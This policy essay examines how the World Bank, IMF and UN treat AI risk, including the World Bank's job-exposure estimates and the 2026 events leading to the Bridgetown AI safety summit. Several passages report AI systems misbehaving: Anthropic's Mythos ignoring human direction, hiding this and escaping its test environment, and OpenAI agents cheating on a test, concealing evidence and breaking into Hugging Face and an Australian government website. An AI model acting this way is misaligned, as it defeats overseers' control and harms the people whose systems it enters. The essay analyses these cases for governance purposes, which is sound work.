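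A few countries may eventually advance the technology by building leading models themselves, but the Bank considers this unrealistic for most of its clients in the near future. The largest American AI companies expected to spend more than $750 billion on infrastructure in 2026, more than the annual output of many developing countries.

The advice centres on adaptation. The Bank especially favours "small AI", meaning tools that do a narrow job and work where electricity, internet access and computing power are scarce. Its summary page lists three roles for governments. As enablers they provide power, connectivity and education, as users they test and buy tools for public services, and as regulators they start with voluntary industry standards and existing laws.

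The evidence for the benefits is weaker than the foreword's tone suggests, and the World Bank is open about this. A review for the report found 9,762 studies of AI in healthcare. Only 17 gave causal evidence from poor settings on how tools for frontline health workers affected health, quality of care or efficiency. The team still urged governments to act now, because waiting can also do harm. Advocates of work on AI control likewise argue against waiting for evidence that may arrive late. The two cases differ, though, because a ministry can stop a failed pilot project with little loss, and people have at least tried the health tools.

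### How the Bank arrived at 4.5 per cent

The most quoted result is that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, could automate 4.5 per cent of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 per cent in high-income ones. According to the World Bank (2026), a further 16.2 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries could become meaningfully more productive, compared with 18.7 per cent in high-income ones.

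The calculation starts with an index from the International Labour Organization and the Polish research institute NASK, which scores occupations by how far generative AI could technically do their tasks. The researchers count an occupation as exposed if it falls in one of the index's four exposure bands, which contain about a quarter of all occupations. They assume that AI is more likely to automate jobs with high exposure and to help workers in jobs with medium exposure. They then calculate each group's share of employment, using data from 137 countries. Poor countries score low mainly because so many of their people farm, trade or do other manual work.

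This estimate covers what the technology could do to today's jobs, but not when. It does not predict how many people employers will dismiss, which also depends on wages, laws and customers. The World Bank notes that the estimate leaves out tasks that do not exist yet.

The result also depends heavily on the score above which researchers count an occupation as exposed. If they use the median, the total share of exposed jobs rises to about the level in a 2024 study by Cazzaniga and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), almost 40 per cent worldwide. The Bank's two figures for developing countries add up to 20.7 per cent. Neither threshold is wrong, but a figure of 40 per cent will probably alarm a minister more than one of 4.5 per cent.

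Indermit Gill wrote in the foreword that AI could automate more than a third of jobs in high-income economies, over twice the 14.2 per cent in the Overview. He may have combined the figures for jobs at risk and jobs that AI could improve, which add up to 32.9 per cent.

For long-range questions, the greater weakness is that the index covers generative AI as specialists judged it in 2025. The Bank itself describes a move towards agents that carry out whole sequences of tasks, and says the length of tasks they can complete doubles every seven months. The UN's scientific panel had put the recent doubling time at 4.6 months. The 4.5 per cent figure doesn't include either estimate, so a government can reasonably use it to decide whom to help this year, but not as a forecast for 2030.

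The Bank did warn that the effects could grow. Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026) reported that, in the long run, AI could remove many of the middle-class jobs through which people escape poverty. Call centres and back offices are the clearest cases. One large freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39 per cent in 2025, although other studies found no measurable effect or suggested that outsourcing could grow.

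### Who gains most

The World Bank's growth estimates suggest that advanced economies have more to gain from AI than developing ones, although Indermit Gill writes the opposite in his foreword. In the most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth (the rate an economy can sustain without overheating) during the 2020s from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent a year in developing countries and from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent in advanced economies.

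Without AI, developing countries would therefore grow 2.9 percentage points faster than rich ones, and in the optimistic scenario only 1.3 points faster. They would be better off than before, but would catch up less than half as fast. The team attributes about two-thirds of the gap in productivity gains to faster adoption in rich countries, which is a good argument for its advice on adoption.

All of these growth estimates draw on studies from 2023 to 2026 of AI that helps people do existing work, so they do not show what would happen if AI could do most of the work itself.

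### How the Bank treats risk

The risks in the Overview are lost jobs, bias, fraud, surveillance, higher electricity prices and dependence on a few foreign companies, all of which ministries already know from other fields. Some are grave. For example, autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance tools such as facial recognition after political unrest.

"Artificial general intelligence" appears once in the Overview. "Superintelligence", "loss of control" and "catastrophic risk" do not appear in the Overview, the foreword or the first chapter. The fourth chapter has a section on future impacts, with a chart showing how the effects vary with the speed of adoption and with whether AI's abilities spread to manual tasks. Both are useful to vary, and the second concerns what AI will be able to do.

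The Bank did cover evidence about human control of AI, in a box on cybersecurity. The box describes tests of Mythos, the Anthropic model that the UN's panel had also discussed. According to Anthropic, the model sometimes ignored human direction and hid that it had done so. It also got out of its testing environment and onto the internet without anyone prompting it, and published an account of its escape. The box calls this "of greater concern", then discusses criminals who use AI to attack governments and companies.

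A cybersecurity specialist needs to know about both criminals who use AI models and AI systems that disobey the organisation using them, but the two problems call for different responses. Better defences help more against a criminal than against an organisation's own AI system, which already has access. The World Bank used an example of an AI system disobeying its organisation to explain the threat from criminals.

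### What the Bank commissioned

The World Bank lists 19 background papers for the report. Their titles show fairly well which questions the team considered worth new research.

| Subject | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and skills | 6 | How exposed export-linked jobs are to AI |
| Adoption by companies | 4 | Firms' use of generative AI in China |
| Government and public services | 3 | AI for frontline health workers in poor settings |
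| AI markets, supply and finance | 3 | Competition between AI companies |
| Trade in services | 1 | Evidence from the United States |
| Use of generative AI by country | 1 | Global trends in 2025 |
| National AI strategies | 1 | A survey of published strategies |

More than half the papers concern workers or companies, which the Bank's economists can study with job advertisements, surveys and trade data. None of the titles is about how capable AI may become or whether people can control it. Some papers may still discuss these questions, since a paper on jobs may contain assumptions about future capabilities. But no researcher had the task of checking whether those assumptions were reasonable.

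One more paper would have been a small addition. The Bank's economists could have used the scenarios for 2030 that the OECD had published six months earlier, instead of writing their own. The Bank also has suitable methods, since one box in the report estimates AI's effects on growth and jobs across the whole Polish economy.

### The case for leaving AGI to others

The Bank's clients have urgent problems that do not depend on AI forecasts. According to the World Bank, developing economies are in their weakest period of average growth for three decades. In sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools lack reliable electricity, and almost 90% of ten-year-olds cannot read a simple text. Finance ministries in such countries have few officials available to study scenarios about superintelligence.

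These governments also have little influence over leading AI models. But they can decide whether a clinic uses an AI tool, so they can follow advice about clinics. Talk of catastrophe might even frighten them away from useful tools. Indermit Gill compared this with the Industrial Revolution. At its start, Britain was roughly four times richer per person than India, and by the end of the twentieth century it was ten times richer.

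This argument strongly supports the Bank's priorities, but it gives less support for telling poor countries to leave the question of control to others, since a loss of control would also affect countries that did not build the system. In the UN advisory body's survey, respondents outside the Western group were more concerned about unintended autonomous actions than those inside it. The Bank also advised developing countries to take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where they will have to judge the scientific panel's warnings on control.

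### Advice that depends on future capabilities

Another objection is that the Bank's practical advice still relies on a forecast of AI progress, even though the Bank set forecasting aside. To recommend that a country buy, adapt or train for a technology, an adviser has to assume roughly what it will be able to do while the investment lasts. Careful adaptation remains useful for years if AI improves slowly, but some of that work may be out of date before it is finished if AI improves very fast.

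In a hypothetical case, an agriculture ministry takes the Bank's advice and pays for a crop-advice service in a language that AI models handle badly. It collects recordings and soil data, has a local company adapt an open model (one that anyone can download and modify), trains its field officers to check the answers and signs a five-year contract.

| What the ministry paid for | If progress is slow | If progress is very fast |
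|---|---|---|
| Electricity and phone coverage | Useful throughout | Useful throughout |
| Recordings and soil data | Improve the adapted model for years | Still useful for testing newer models |
| The adapted model | Remains the best tool in that language | A general model overtakes it in a year or two |
| Training for field officers | They catch mistakes and visit farms | They make fewer corrections, but must take over if the service fails |
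| Five-year contract | Reasonable | Ties the ministry to an inferior product |

The advice passes this test fairly well. The World Bank puts electricity, schooling and data first, which keep their value in both cases. It also recommends repeated checks on whether a tool works, and contracts that let governments change suppliers. A ministry that followed all of this advice would lose little except the adapted model.

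In the fast case, the service might by 2030 be an agent that orders seed, negotiates prices and pays suppliers for a million farmers. The ministry would then need to know whether it could stop the agent in the middle of a planting season, and whether the agent would comply. The slow case does not raise this question, and checking the accuracy of crop advice in 2026 would not answer it.

Career advice is more likely to go wrong, because people train for careers that last decades. The Bank expects AI to take over some expert tasks and so open skilled jobs to people with less training. A junior insurance officer might become a branch manager, and a policy analyst might become a town planner. Such moves are possible as long as AI does the hardest tasks and leaves enough of the others to people. If AI can also do the rest within a few years, the planning job the analyst trained for may disappear.

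The team did examine one assumption of this kind. Adaptation relies on open models, but the share of notable new models that developers release openly has fallen steadily since 2020, so the second chapter warns that today's favourable conditions may not last. The Bank could have treated capabilities the same way, by saying which recommendations would change if AI agents could soon do most office work.

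### AGI in the language of the IMF

The IMF monitors its members' economies and lends to governments in financial difficulty. In December 2023, more than two years before the OECD's scenarios, its magazine *Finance & Development* published three scenarios by Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia. In the first, AI raises productivity much as earlier technologies did, and workers who lose their jobs find better ones. AGI arrives within 20 years in the second scenario and within five in the third. In both, output grows faster, but wages eventually collapse because machines can do any task someone might pay a person to do.

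Korinek wanted governments to prepare for all three scenarios because nobody knew which was right. His essay counts as a mention on the scale of uptake. The magazine publishes its contributors' own opinions, so publishing the essay did not mean the IMF accepted that AGI would arrive within five years, or even 20.

The essay still shows how much of a long-range question an economic institution can take up. Korinek considered how far and how fast AI's capabilities might advance, which the Bank had set aside, and stated the results in terms of growth and wages. The IMF's economists routinely discuss both with finance ministries, and can extend the discussion to tax revenue.

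Suppose a government raises half its revenue from taxes on wages. If total wages fall by 20 per cent and tax rates stay the same, the government loses a tenth of its revenue, just as more people need support. It could tax profits more heavily, but the companies that earn them may be abroad. A finance ministry can work through this problem without taking a view on whether machines can think. The IMF has reason to ask about it because such a government may soon need a loan.

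The World Bank warned governments against tax rules that make software cheaper than workers, and noted that workers' share of income tends to fall in European regions with more AI patents. But it did not ask how a government would fund itself if wages stopped being the main source of income.

Loss of control is harder to express in economic terms. Analyses of growth, wages and revenue describe an economy in which AI systems do what their owners want, however unequal the results. An economist could add the risk as a possible disaster, as some do for wars or financial crises, but would need some idea of its probability and cost. Without that, even analyses that include AGI leave the risk out.

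The IMF's better-known figures on AI are ordinary impact assessments. Besides the study of exposed jobs, the IMF has estimated that AI could add about 4 per cent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over the next decade under the right circumstances, according to Daily Sabah's *AI gives lifeline to developing nations in weak growth era*. That is roughly 0.4 per cent a year, which is useful for a budget forecast but is a far smaller change than human labour losing its value.

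### Counting incident response teams

According to a box on cybersecurity in the World Bank's report, high-income countries host more than 500 incident response teams, but only six low-income countries have one that belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association. A UN envoy later used this contrast to argue that poorer countries need more AI safety capacity.

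The first number counts teams and the second counts countries, so it is wrong to say that rich countries have more than 80 times as many teams. A rich country can have dozens of teams, because companies, banks and universities run their own, and a poor country with three member teams would still count once. Teams outside the association do not count towards the six.

It would be fairer to say that about a quarter of the 25 low-income countries have a team in the association. That is still a serious shortage and supports the envoy's general point.

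These are also computer security teams, which deal with break-ins, malicious software and stolen data. The figure does not show how many countries have people who can test an AI model or investigate why an agent disobeyed its instructions. In most countries, however, a computer security team would probably be the first to notice if AI agents broke into a hospital or a power company. The team might take some time to realise that no person was directing the agents.

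## From the Hugging Face incident to the Bridgetown summit, July to December 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person directed the individual steps. *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous agent system. A few days later OpenAI identified the agents as its own.

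The UN's scientific panel had warned on 1 July that the field lacked reliable methods for keeping control of such agents. When governments met in Geneva the following week, control was not one of their themes, and the panel had no plans for a brief on it. By the end of November, the panel had published a brief on control, the Security Council had held a meeting on the subject, more than 30 governments had signed a declaration about it, and the Secretary-General had asked member states for an international framework.

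### A brief in nine weeks

The panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September, 67 days after Hugging Face's disclosure and before the briefs it had been planning in July. The incident therefore changed what a UN body worked on, which is the incident's most direct traceable effect.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* as an "advance unedited version", apparently to have it ready for the world leaders arriving in New York that week. According to the brief, the panel drew on disclosures by both companies, wider research and an investigation by METR, which had reported on 26 August, less than four weeks earlier. The panel could not have written the brief if the companies had kept the incident secret.

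The panel defined loss of control as a situation where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By that definition the incident was a partial case, since the safeguards failed to constrain the agents but people stopped them. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The quoted description is only half right, because the systems the agents broke into were real but OpenAI was training and testing the agents at the time.

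The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes two lessons governments could draw from the incident. The obvious one is that somebody neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one, in the panel's view, is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel's reasoning, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, is that greater capability usually reduces errors caused by a lack of knowledge, but makes a system better at pursuing a goal its users do not share. OpenAI's agents had set out to cheat on a test and conceal the evidence, which no developer had asked them to do.

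The choice between these lessons matters because the obvious one leads to better firewalls, which ministries already know how to buy. A warning about loss of control needed preparation, as Kingdon's account implies. The panel had done that preparation in its July report, so it could connect the break-in to loss of control within weeks.

It separated what the incident showed from what might follow, and examined how the same mechanisms could become more dangerous in more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control or give a probability or date for one, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as a sign that people will stay in control. This was an improvement on the vaguer July report, and closer to what Haas thought leaders want from experts.

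The panel kept more strictly to its rule against recommendations this time. It presented practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, as options for governments. But it also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", the principle that a threat to one state concerns all states. Diplomats associate this phrase with the Security Council, which was due to meet two days later.

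### Counting the speeches

UN officials used counts of speeches to show how much attention AI received that week. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a blog post from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, cites a UN count that 128 of 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI during the high-level week, compared with three in 2017, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

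The figure of 128 covers speeches in the Assembly hall, while Gill's covers the whole week, which presumably includes other meetings. That may be why Gill's figure is higher, even though it counts raising a concern, a stricter test than mentioning the subject.

A count of speeches also does not show what the speakers wanted. US President Donald Trump mentioned AI on 22 September to say that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" it. The UN would also have counted a speech that asked for help with a data centre. Comparisons with 2017 and September 2022 are little help in estimating the incident's effect, because both came before the release of ChatGPT and much of the increase may have happened before the incident. An estimate would require the figure for September 2025.

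Days before the session opened, Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

### The Security Council hears from the companies

France held the Council's presidency in September 2026 and convened a meeting on frontier AI for the 23rd, chaired by its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including a loss of human control.

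France had to explain why the Security Council, which is responsible for peace and security, should discuss AI. It pointed to misuse, arguing that AI puts dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise within more people's reach. A European diplomat, however, said in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* that the main aim was to draw attention to practical risks of losing control, such as algorithms interacting and starting a war. Governments seem to have found it easier to justify the Council's authority by citing misuse, even when they were just as worried about losing control.

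Bengio told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent". Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them. Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026) reports that he also called for governments to license frontier AI. His panel had avoided making recommendations two days earlier, but the rule for its reports evidently did not apply to a co-chair's briefing.

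Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "we could lose control of the future to AI". He said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. He asked for common standards for measuring capabilities, quick reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to share information about new threats.

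Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". His co-founder Jack Clark had briefed the Council in 2023 without mentioning extinction. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted international reporting of serious incidents, and ways for states to assess frontier models and verify what others were doing.

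Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face and the only briefer whose company had been the victim, drew a different conclusion. He said the company had also used AI to defend itself, choosing a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. His experience was an argument for wide access to capable models, which many people worried about loss of control would like to limit.

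On the same day, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and read non-public files.

The United States and China interpreted these events according to their existing interests, much as Haas would predict. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand". He wanted UN bodies to share good practice and help countries build their own expertise. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for better emergency response and cooperation across borders. Business Today's *'Poorly managed AI poses existential risk'* reports that he also criticised attempts by major powers to preserve a technological monopoly, and defended open-source AI. Neither country had changed its position much since the Assembly appointed the scientific panel in February.

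In the UN Security Council's AI debate of September 2025, Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, said he expected a flood of "super-powerful AI" and saw resilience as the only way forward, according to the United Nations. A year later the foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that AI companies were telling governments not to leave the prevention of disaster to them. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he added.

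The meeting counts as a mention on the scale of uptake, as the 2023 meeting did, but loss of control was now on the programme and no longer depended on one scientist to raise it.

### Two calls from governments

Norway and Finland had already gone further in a declaration their leaders presented outside the Council on 21 September. It said that AI must remain under human direction and control. The signatories wanted states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when AI passes certain capability thresholds, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

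An institution of the kind Norway and Finland described would decide when AI had passed the thresholds. Nobody had that job for the advisory body's 2024 warning signs. However, the signatories agreed only to explore the idea, and somebody would still have to choose the thresholds.

The declaration had 22 signatories at its launch. Shortly before the Bridgetown summit, Gill put the number at 32 states and the European Commission. That is about a sixth of the UN's members, and a third of the 97 governments that the campaign for a special session on AGI would need. But no previous campaign had got serving governments to ask for an international response to the risk of losing control.

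The French initiative, the Paris Call for AI Security, also has companies among its signatories. Gill counted 17 states and 10 AI developers. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that President Emmanuel Macron, in a video message to the summit, gave the figures as 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. Another government and another company may have signed between the two counts, or the two men may have counted differently. The safest figures are therefore 17 or 18 governments and 10 or 11 developers. Adding these governments to Norway and Finland's 32 states could count some of them twice, because some may have signed both calls.

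Macron argued that companies should have to accept the call's principles before selling in a market. If enough governments required this, developers would have a commercial reason to comply, even without a UN vote. The governments would first need to agree on what compliance means and how to check it.

### Washington and Beijing talk to each other

The United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models, held their own talks on AI risk. Before Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, officials had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security. During the visit Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The next day the United States announced a channel for AI incidents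 and a regular exchange that it called the Super Intelligence Dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Three days earlier, Trump had told the Assembly that he rejected global control of AI. His government was evidently willing to discuss dangerous AI with a foreign power, and objected mainly to giving the UN a say. Advocates had spent years looking for milder ways to describe loss of control, but for the US the main obstacle may have been the UN's role rather than the wording.

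A bilateral channel between Washington and Beijing is quick, and both governments have authority over the companies concerned. But the other 191 UN members have no part in it. The channel would give Australia no right to be told if an American company's agent broke into a ministry in Canberra. It is also uncertain whether the Hugging Face break-in, in which an American developer's agents attacked a private platform, would have been serious enough to report.

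### Who came to Bridgetown

Guterres and the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November. Gill had expected about 150 people in person and online. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, citing advance information from the UN, gives a figure of more than 250. Gill announced guests including ministers from Norway and Finland, industry leaders, heads of AI safety institutes and members of the scientific panel. The United States was to send a senior diplomat, and Gill expected experts from China. Macron and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke by video.

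The hosts planned no negotiated text. Gill had said to expect calls to action and pledges, and Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* describes the aim as finding principles and methods that states could adapt to their own systems. A negotiated text would have either needed American agreement or put the American refusal on record, and Trump and Kratsios had already ruled out agreeing to anything resembling global governance. Guterres and Mottley could issue their own statement without asking anyone, which is probably why they did.

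As usual, that freedom came with little guaranteed support. The closing statement included no firm funding, it was unclear which governments would endorse it, and *Berliner Zeitung* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

### The proposed framework

Guterres used the summit to call for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists what he wanted it to include:

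- shared safety measures;
- common approaches to testing;
- clear safeguards and standards;
- basic transparency requirements;
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models;
- support so that every country can put these into practice.

The framework would also require serious incidents to be reported across borders. According to Gill, it would be a structure within which countries build their own safety institutions, not a treaty or a regulation. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres likewise ruled out a single model for all in his opening speech, and wanted national assessments that other countries could compare with their own.

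This modesty is difficult to reconcile with the "independent and credible oversight" that Guterres also wanted. Independent evaluators need access to unreleased models, and the companies with the most important ones are mainly American and Chinese. Without a law or treaty, evaluators can get that access only if the companies consent. If the United States refused to take part, the framework would work best for governments that have no frontier developer to oversee.

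In his speech, Guterres urged states to develop the framework within a year, but at the close he asked them to "begin discussions", according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. Governments could easily begin discussions without developing the framework in that time.

The table compares his framework with proposals that others had made in September.

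| Proposal | Who made it | In the framework? |
|---|---|---|
| Common tests and standards for advanced models | Altman, Amodei | Yes |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Bengio, Altman, Amodei | Yes |
| Verification of what developers do | Amodei, Norway and Finland | Partly, as independent evaluation and oversight |
| Ban on using AI to make biological weapons | Amodei | Not listed |
| Licences for frontier AI | Bengio | Not listed |
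| Evidence of control before a company builds a system | Altman | Not listed |
| Meetings of states when AI passes set thresholds | Norway and Finland | Not listed |
| Slower development | Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, outside the Council | Not listed |

The measures Guterres kept would help officials learn about dangerous systems. He left out most of those that would stop a company from building one. He said he did not want to stop innovation, only to make sure that people's ability to manage the technology keeps pace with it. It was unusual that three of the industry's best-known executives were asking for a slowdown while the head of the UN was not.

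Governments left incident reporting out of the Global Digital Compact in 2024. After a widely known incident, a scientist, two chief executives and the Secretary-General all asked for incident reporting within ten weeks.

### Why access and language shared the programme

One of the summit's roundtables covered access, inclusion and linguistic diversity. Gill explained that developing countries feared missing the benefits of AI. Many of them would have seen a Caribbean summit that dealt only with rogue agents as another meeting about foreign companies.

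Guterres offered a capacity-building fund, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, though the closing statement named no donors. He also pointed to a UN-supported network of 27 training centres in five regions. Gill cited the World Bank's comparison of computer security teams in rich and poor countries to argue that capacity to respond to AI incidents was just as uneven.

A new brief by the scientific panel connected language to safety and stressed the value of testing models in the languages people speak. UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules* reports that Vukosi Marivate, a panel member from the University of Pretoria, said models perform worse, and may be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. For example, a company might train a model to refuse a dangerous request in English but never check whether it refuses the same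 request in Haitian Creole.

This gives a small country a useful role, since its speakers are best placed to run such tests. The tests would catch bad medical advice and missing refusals, but not an agent that behaves well only during testing, which was the panel's concern in September. The focus on language suited the summit because it made safety a subject on which Barbados has expertise that OpenAI may lack. It also shifted the discussion towards problems that more testing can solve.

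Mottley came closer to the question of control. Someone asked her whether an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and whether her government needed a switch to cut off access to AI models in an emergency. She answered yes to both, and wanted the switch to be a condition of purchase. This turns a long-range worry into a clause that a procurement office could write. The clause would protect Barbados from a service it buys, but not from an agent run in another country, which is the most likely source of an attack on the bank in the example.

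### An initiative without an owner

Guterres repeated his proposal the next day, in a Security Council debate on conflict and technology. He asked for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and a framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He highlighted three risks to peace: military uses of AI, disinformation and what Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons* calls an "uncontrolled race" between companies and states. Human control came up mainly in connection with weapons and decisions to kill. The Bridgetown summit had excluded military uses, so he discussed civilian and military AI at separate meetings within two days.

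The talks on autonomous weapons suggest that the framework Guterres wanted within one year could take much longer. Shortly before the summit, governments extended those talks to 2028, fourteen years after they began.

He was also due to leave office at the end of December, a little over five weeks after making the proposal, and governments had not yet selected his successor when the summit took place. He promised to recommend the subject to the next Secretary-General, who would be free to ignore the advice. The proposal had no resolution, budget or lead agency to sustain it after he left.

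Other forums could take it up. Britain holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, and Miliband told the Security Council that Britain would put AI at the centre of its presidency. He spoke of AI in general and did not say whether this would include control. The United States and China are G20 members, but Barbados is not. At the UN, governments could discuss the framework at the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, and again in the later review of the Global Digital Compact.

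### Did the incident or the executives open the window?

Governments paid far more attention to loss of control in September 2026 than in early July. The panel's warning of 1 July probably does not explain this by itself. By late September, agents had also broken into Hugging Face, and Amodei, Altman and Musk had called for slower development. Either event could have opened a policy window. The break-in followed the warning so soon that nobody can know what the warning would have achieved alone.

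The incident is the more likely cause of the panel's brief, which covers only the incident and displaced subjects that the panel had already chosen. It also explains why incident reporting suddenly had so many supporters, since it was, in Kingdon's terms, an old solution that could now be attached to a problem.

The executives' warnings had already been enough to bring AI to the Security Council in 2023, without any accident. In 2026, Miliband gave their alarm as his reason for acting, and Guterres mentioned it in Bridgetown. Even the attention to the incident may have depended on a well-known company speaking about it. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, hardly anyone cared when Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and attention came only with OpenAI's statement on 21 July. But that statement also revealed whose models were responsible, so the delay does not show that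 OpenAI's fame mattered more than the new information.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, went further in the same article, calling the affair primarily a public-relations story in which OpenAI advertised the power of its technology by stressing the danger. If he is right, there is only one explanation, because the incident reached governments as a company's warning. His suspicion of OpenAI's account is reasonable, but it cannot explain why Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, why METR investigated it independently, or why a prime minister reported another intrusion.

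The incident and the executives' warnings are also hard to separate as causes, because the incident may have prompted the warnings. Executives who had just watched agents escape a test had a new reason to ask for a slowdown. On balance, the incident seems to explain what UN officials and experts worked on, while the warnings made it easier for ministers to repeat the concern in public.

The date of Norway and Finland's first draft would help to test this. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his essay calling for a slower pace, on 12 September. Norway and Finland had 22 signatures nine days later, which is very little time to consult 22 governments, so their diplomats had probably started earlier. If the first draft dates from late July or August, the incident is the likelier cause, and if it predates 16 July, neither explanation works. France's choice of subject for the Council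 could be checked in the same way.

A researcher could also count how many of the 128 speeches mention the break-in and how many cite the companies' warnings, then compare both counts with those for September 2025. Interviews with the officials who drafted the speeches would show whether ministers had asked about AI agents or about Altman.

The clearest test of an incident's effect without such warnings would be a serious one at a company whose leaders play down the danger. Governments have not yet faced that case, because the warnings of 2023 came without an incident and those of 2026 came with one.

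## Advocacy and institutional demand: what the evidence shows

António Guterres proposed a framework for AI risk in November 2026, although member states had not requested one in any resolution. Most advocates of long-range AI questions since 2015 have also raised them without being asked. They can press an organisation to take up their question, or they can do the work its members want and hope the organisation will then consider their question too. Both approaches assume that officials pay attention to good evidence. Researchers have tested this assumption on officials who deal with aid, schools and taxes, but not on officials who deal with AI.

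### Reports with a client and reports with readers

Doemeland and Trevino (2014), in *Which World Bank Reports Are Widely Read?*, counted downloads and citations for 1,611 reports that the World Bank published over five years. These were country studies and technical advice, written to answer questions from the Bank's clients. Almost a third (517) had never been downloaded from the Bank's website, and only 13 per cent had reached 250 downloads. Of the 1,201 reports they could trace in Google Scholar, 1,054 had no citations.

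The World Bank responded in a blog post that people had downloaded its publications and data more than 3.4 million times in two years. The reports in the study averaged 110 downloads each, or about 177,000 in total over five years, so most of the Bank's downloads were evidently of other material, such as the flagship reports or databases.

A report can be useful even if few people download it. Many of these reports dealt with narrow technical questions or helped the Bank to design a loan, and such a report may need to reach only one minister. In a survey that Doemeland and Trevino cite, the Bank asked government clients about 210 pieces of work. Clients answered the question on policy change for 113 of them, and 77 per cent of these answers reported a change in policies, regulations or institutions. That is about two-fifths of all 210, even if none of the other work changed anything. However,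 the Bank's project leaders could choose who received the survey, and they probably left out their harshest critics.

A report that a government has requested can therefore matter even if few people read it, but a report on loss of control usually has no such client and depends on other readers finding it. Doemeland and Trevino also found that reports covering several sectors, and the Bank's core reviews of a country's economy, were downloaded more than specialised ones. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a few pages on AI's future in a country's main economic review would reach more officials than a separate paper.

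### How officials handle uncertainty

For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) surveyed 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and headquarters. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. Participants estimated how much programmes such as school meals would raise school enrolment, and assigned probabilities to the possible effects. They then saw invented study results and estimated again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied how precise the results were and whether they were better or worse than the participant had expected.

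They compared the answers with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate)

Here *k* is the variance (a measure of uncertainty) of the old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the study result. Suppose an official expects a gain of 2 percentage points and a study finds 4. If the two are equally uncertain, *k* is one half and the new estimate should be 3. If the study's variance is three times the official's, *k* is one quarter and the estimate should rise only to 2.5.

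In practice, people gave too little weight to how precise the results were, and they adjusted their expectations more in response to good news than to bad. Together, these biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10 per cent larger than the formula would give, and to state a range of likely effects 31 per cent too narrow. Policymakers knew less about the programmes than researchers did, but started out expecting larger effects and were more certain.

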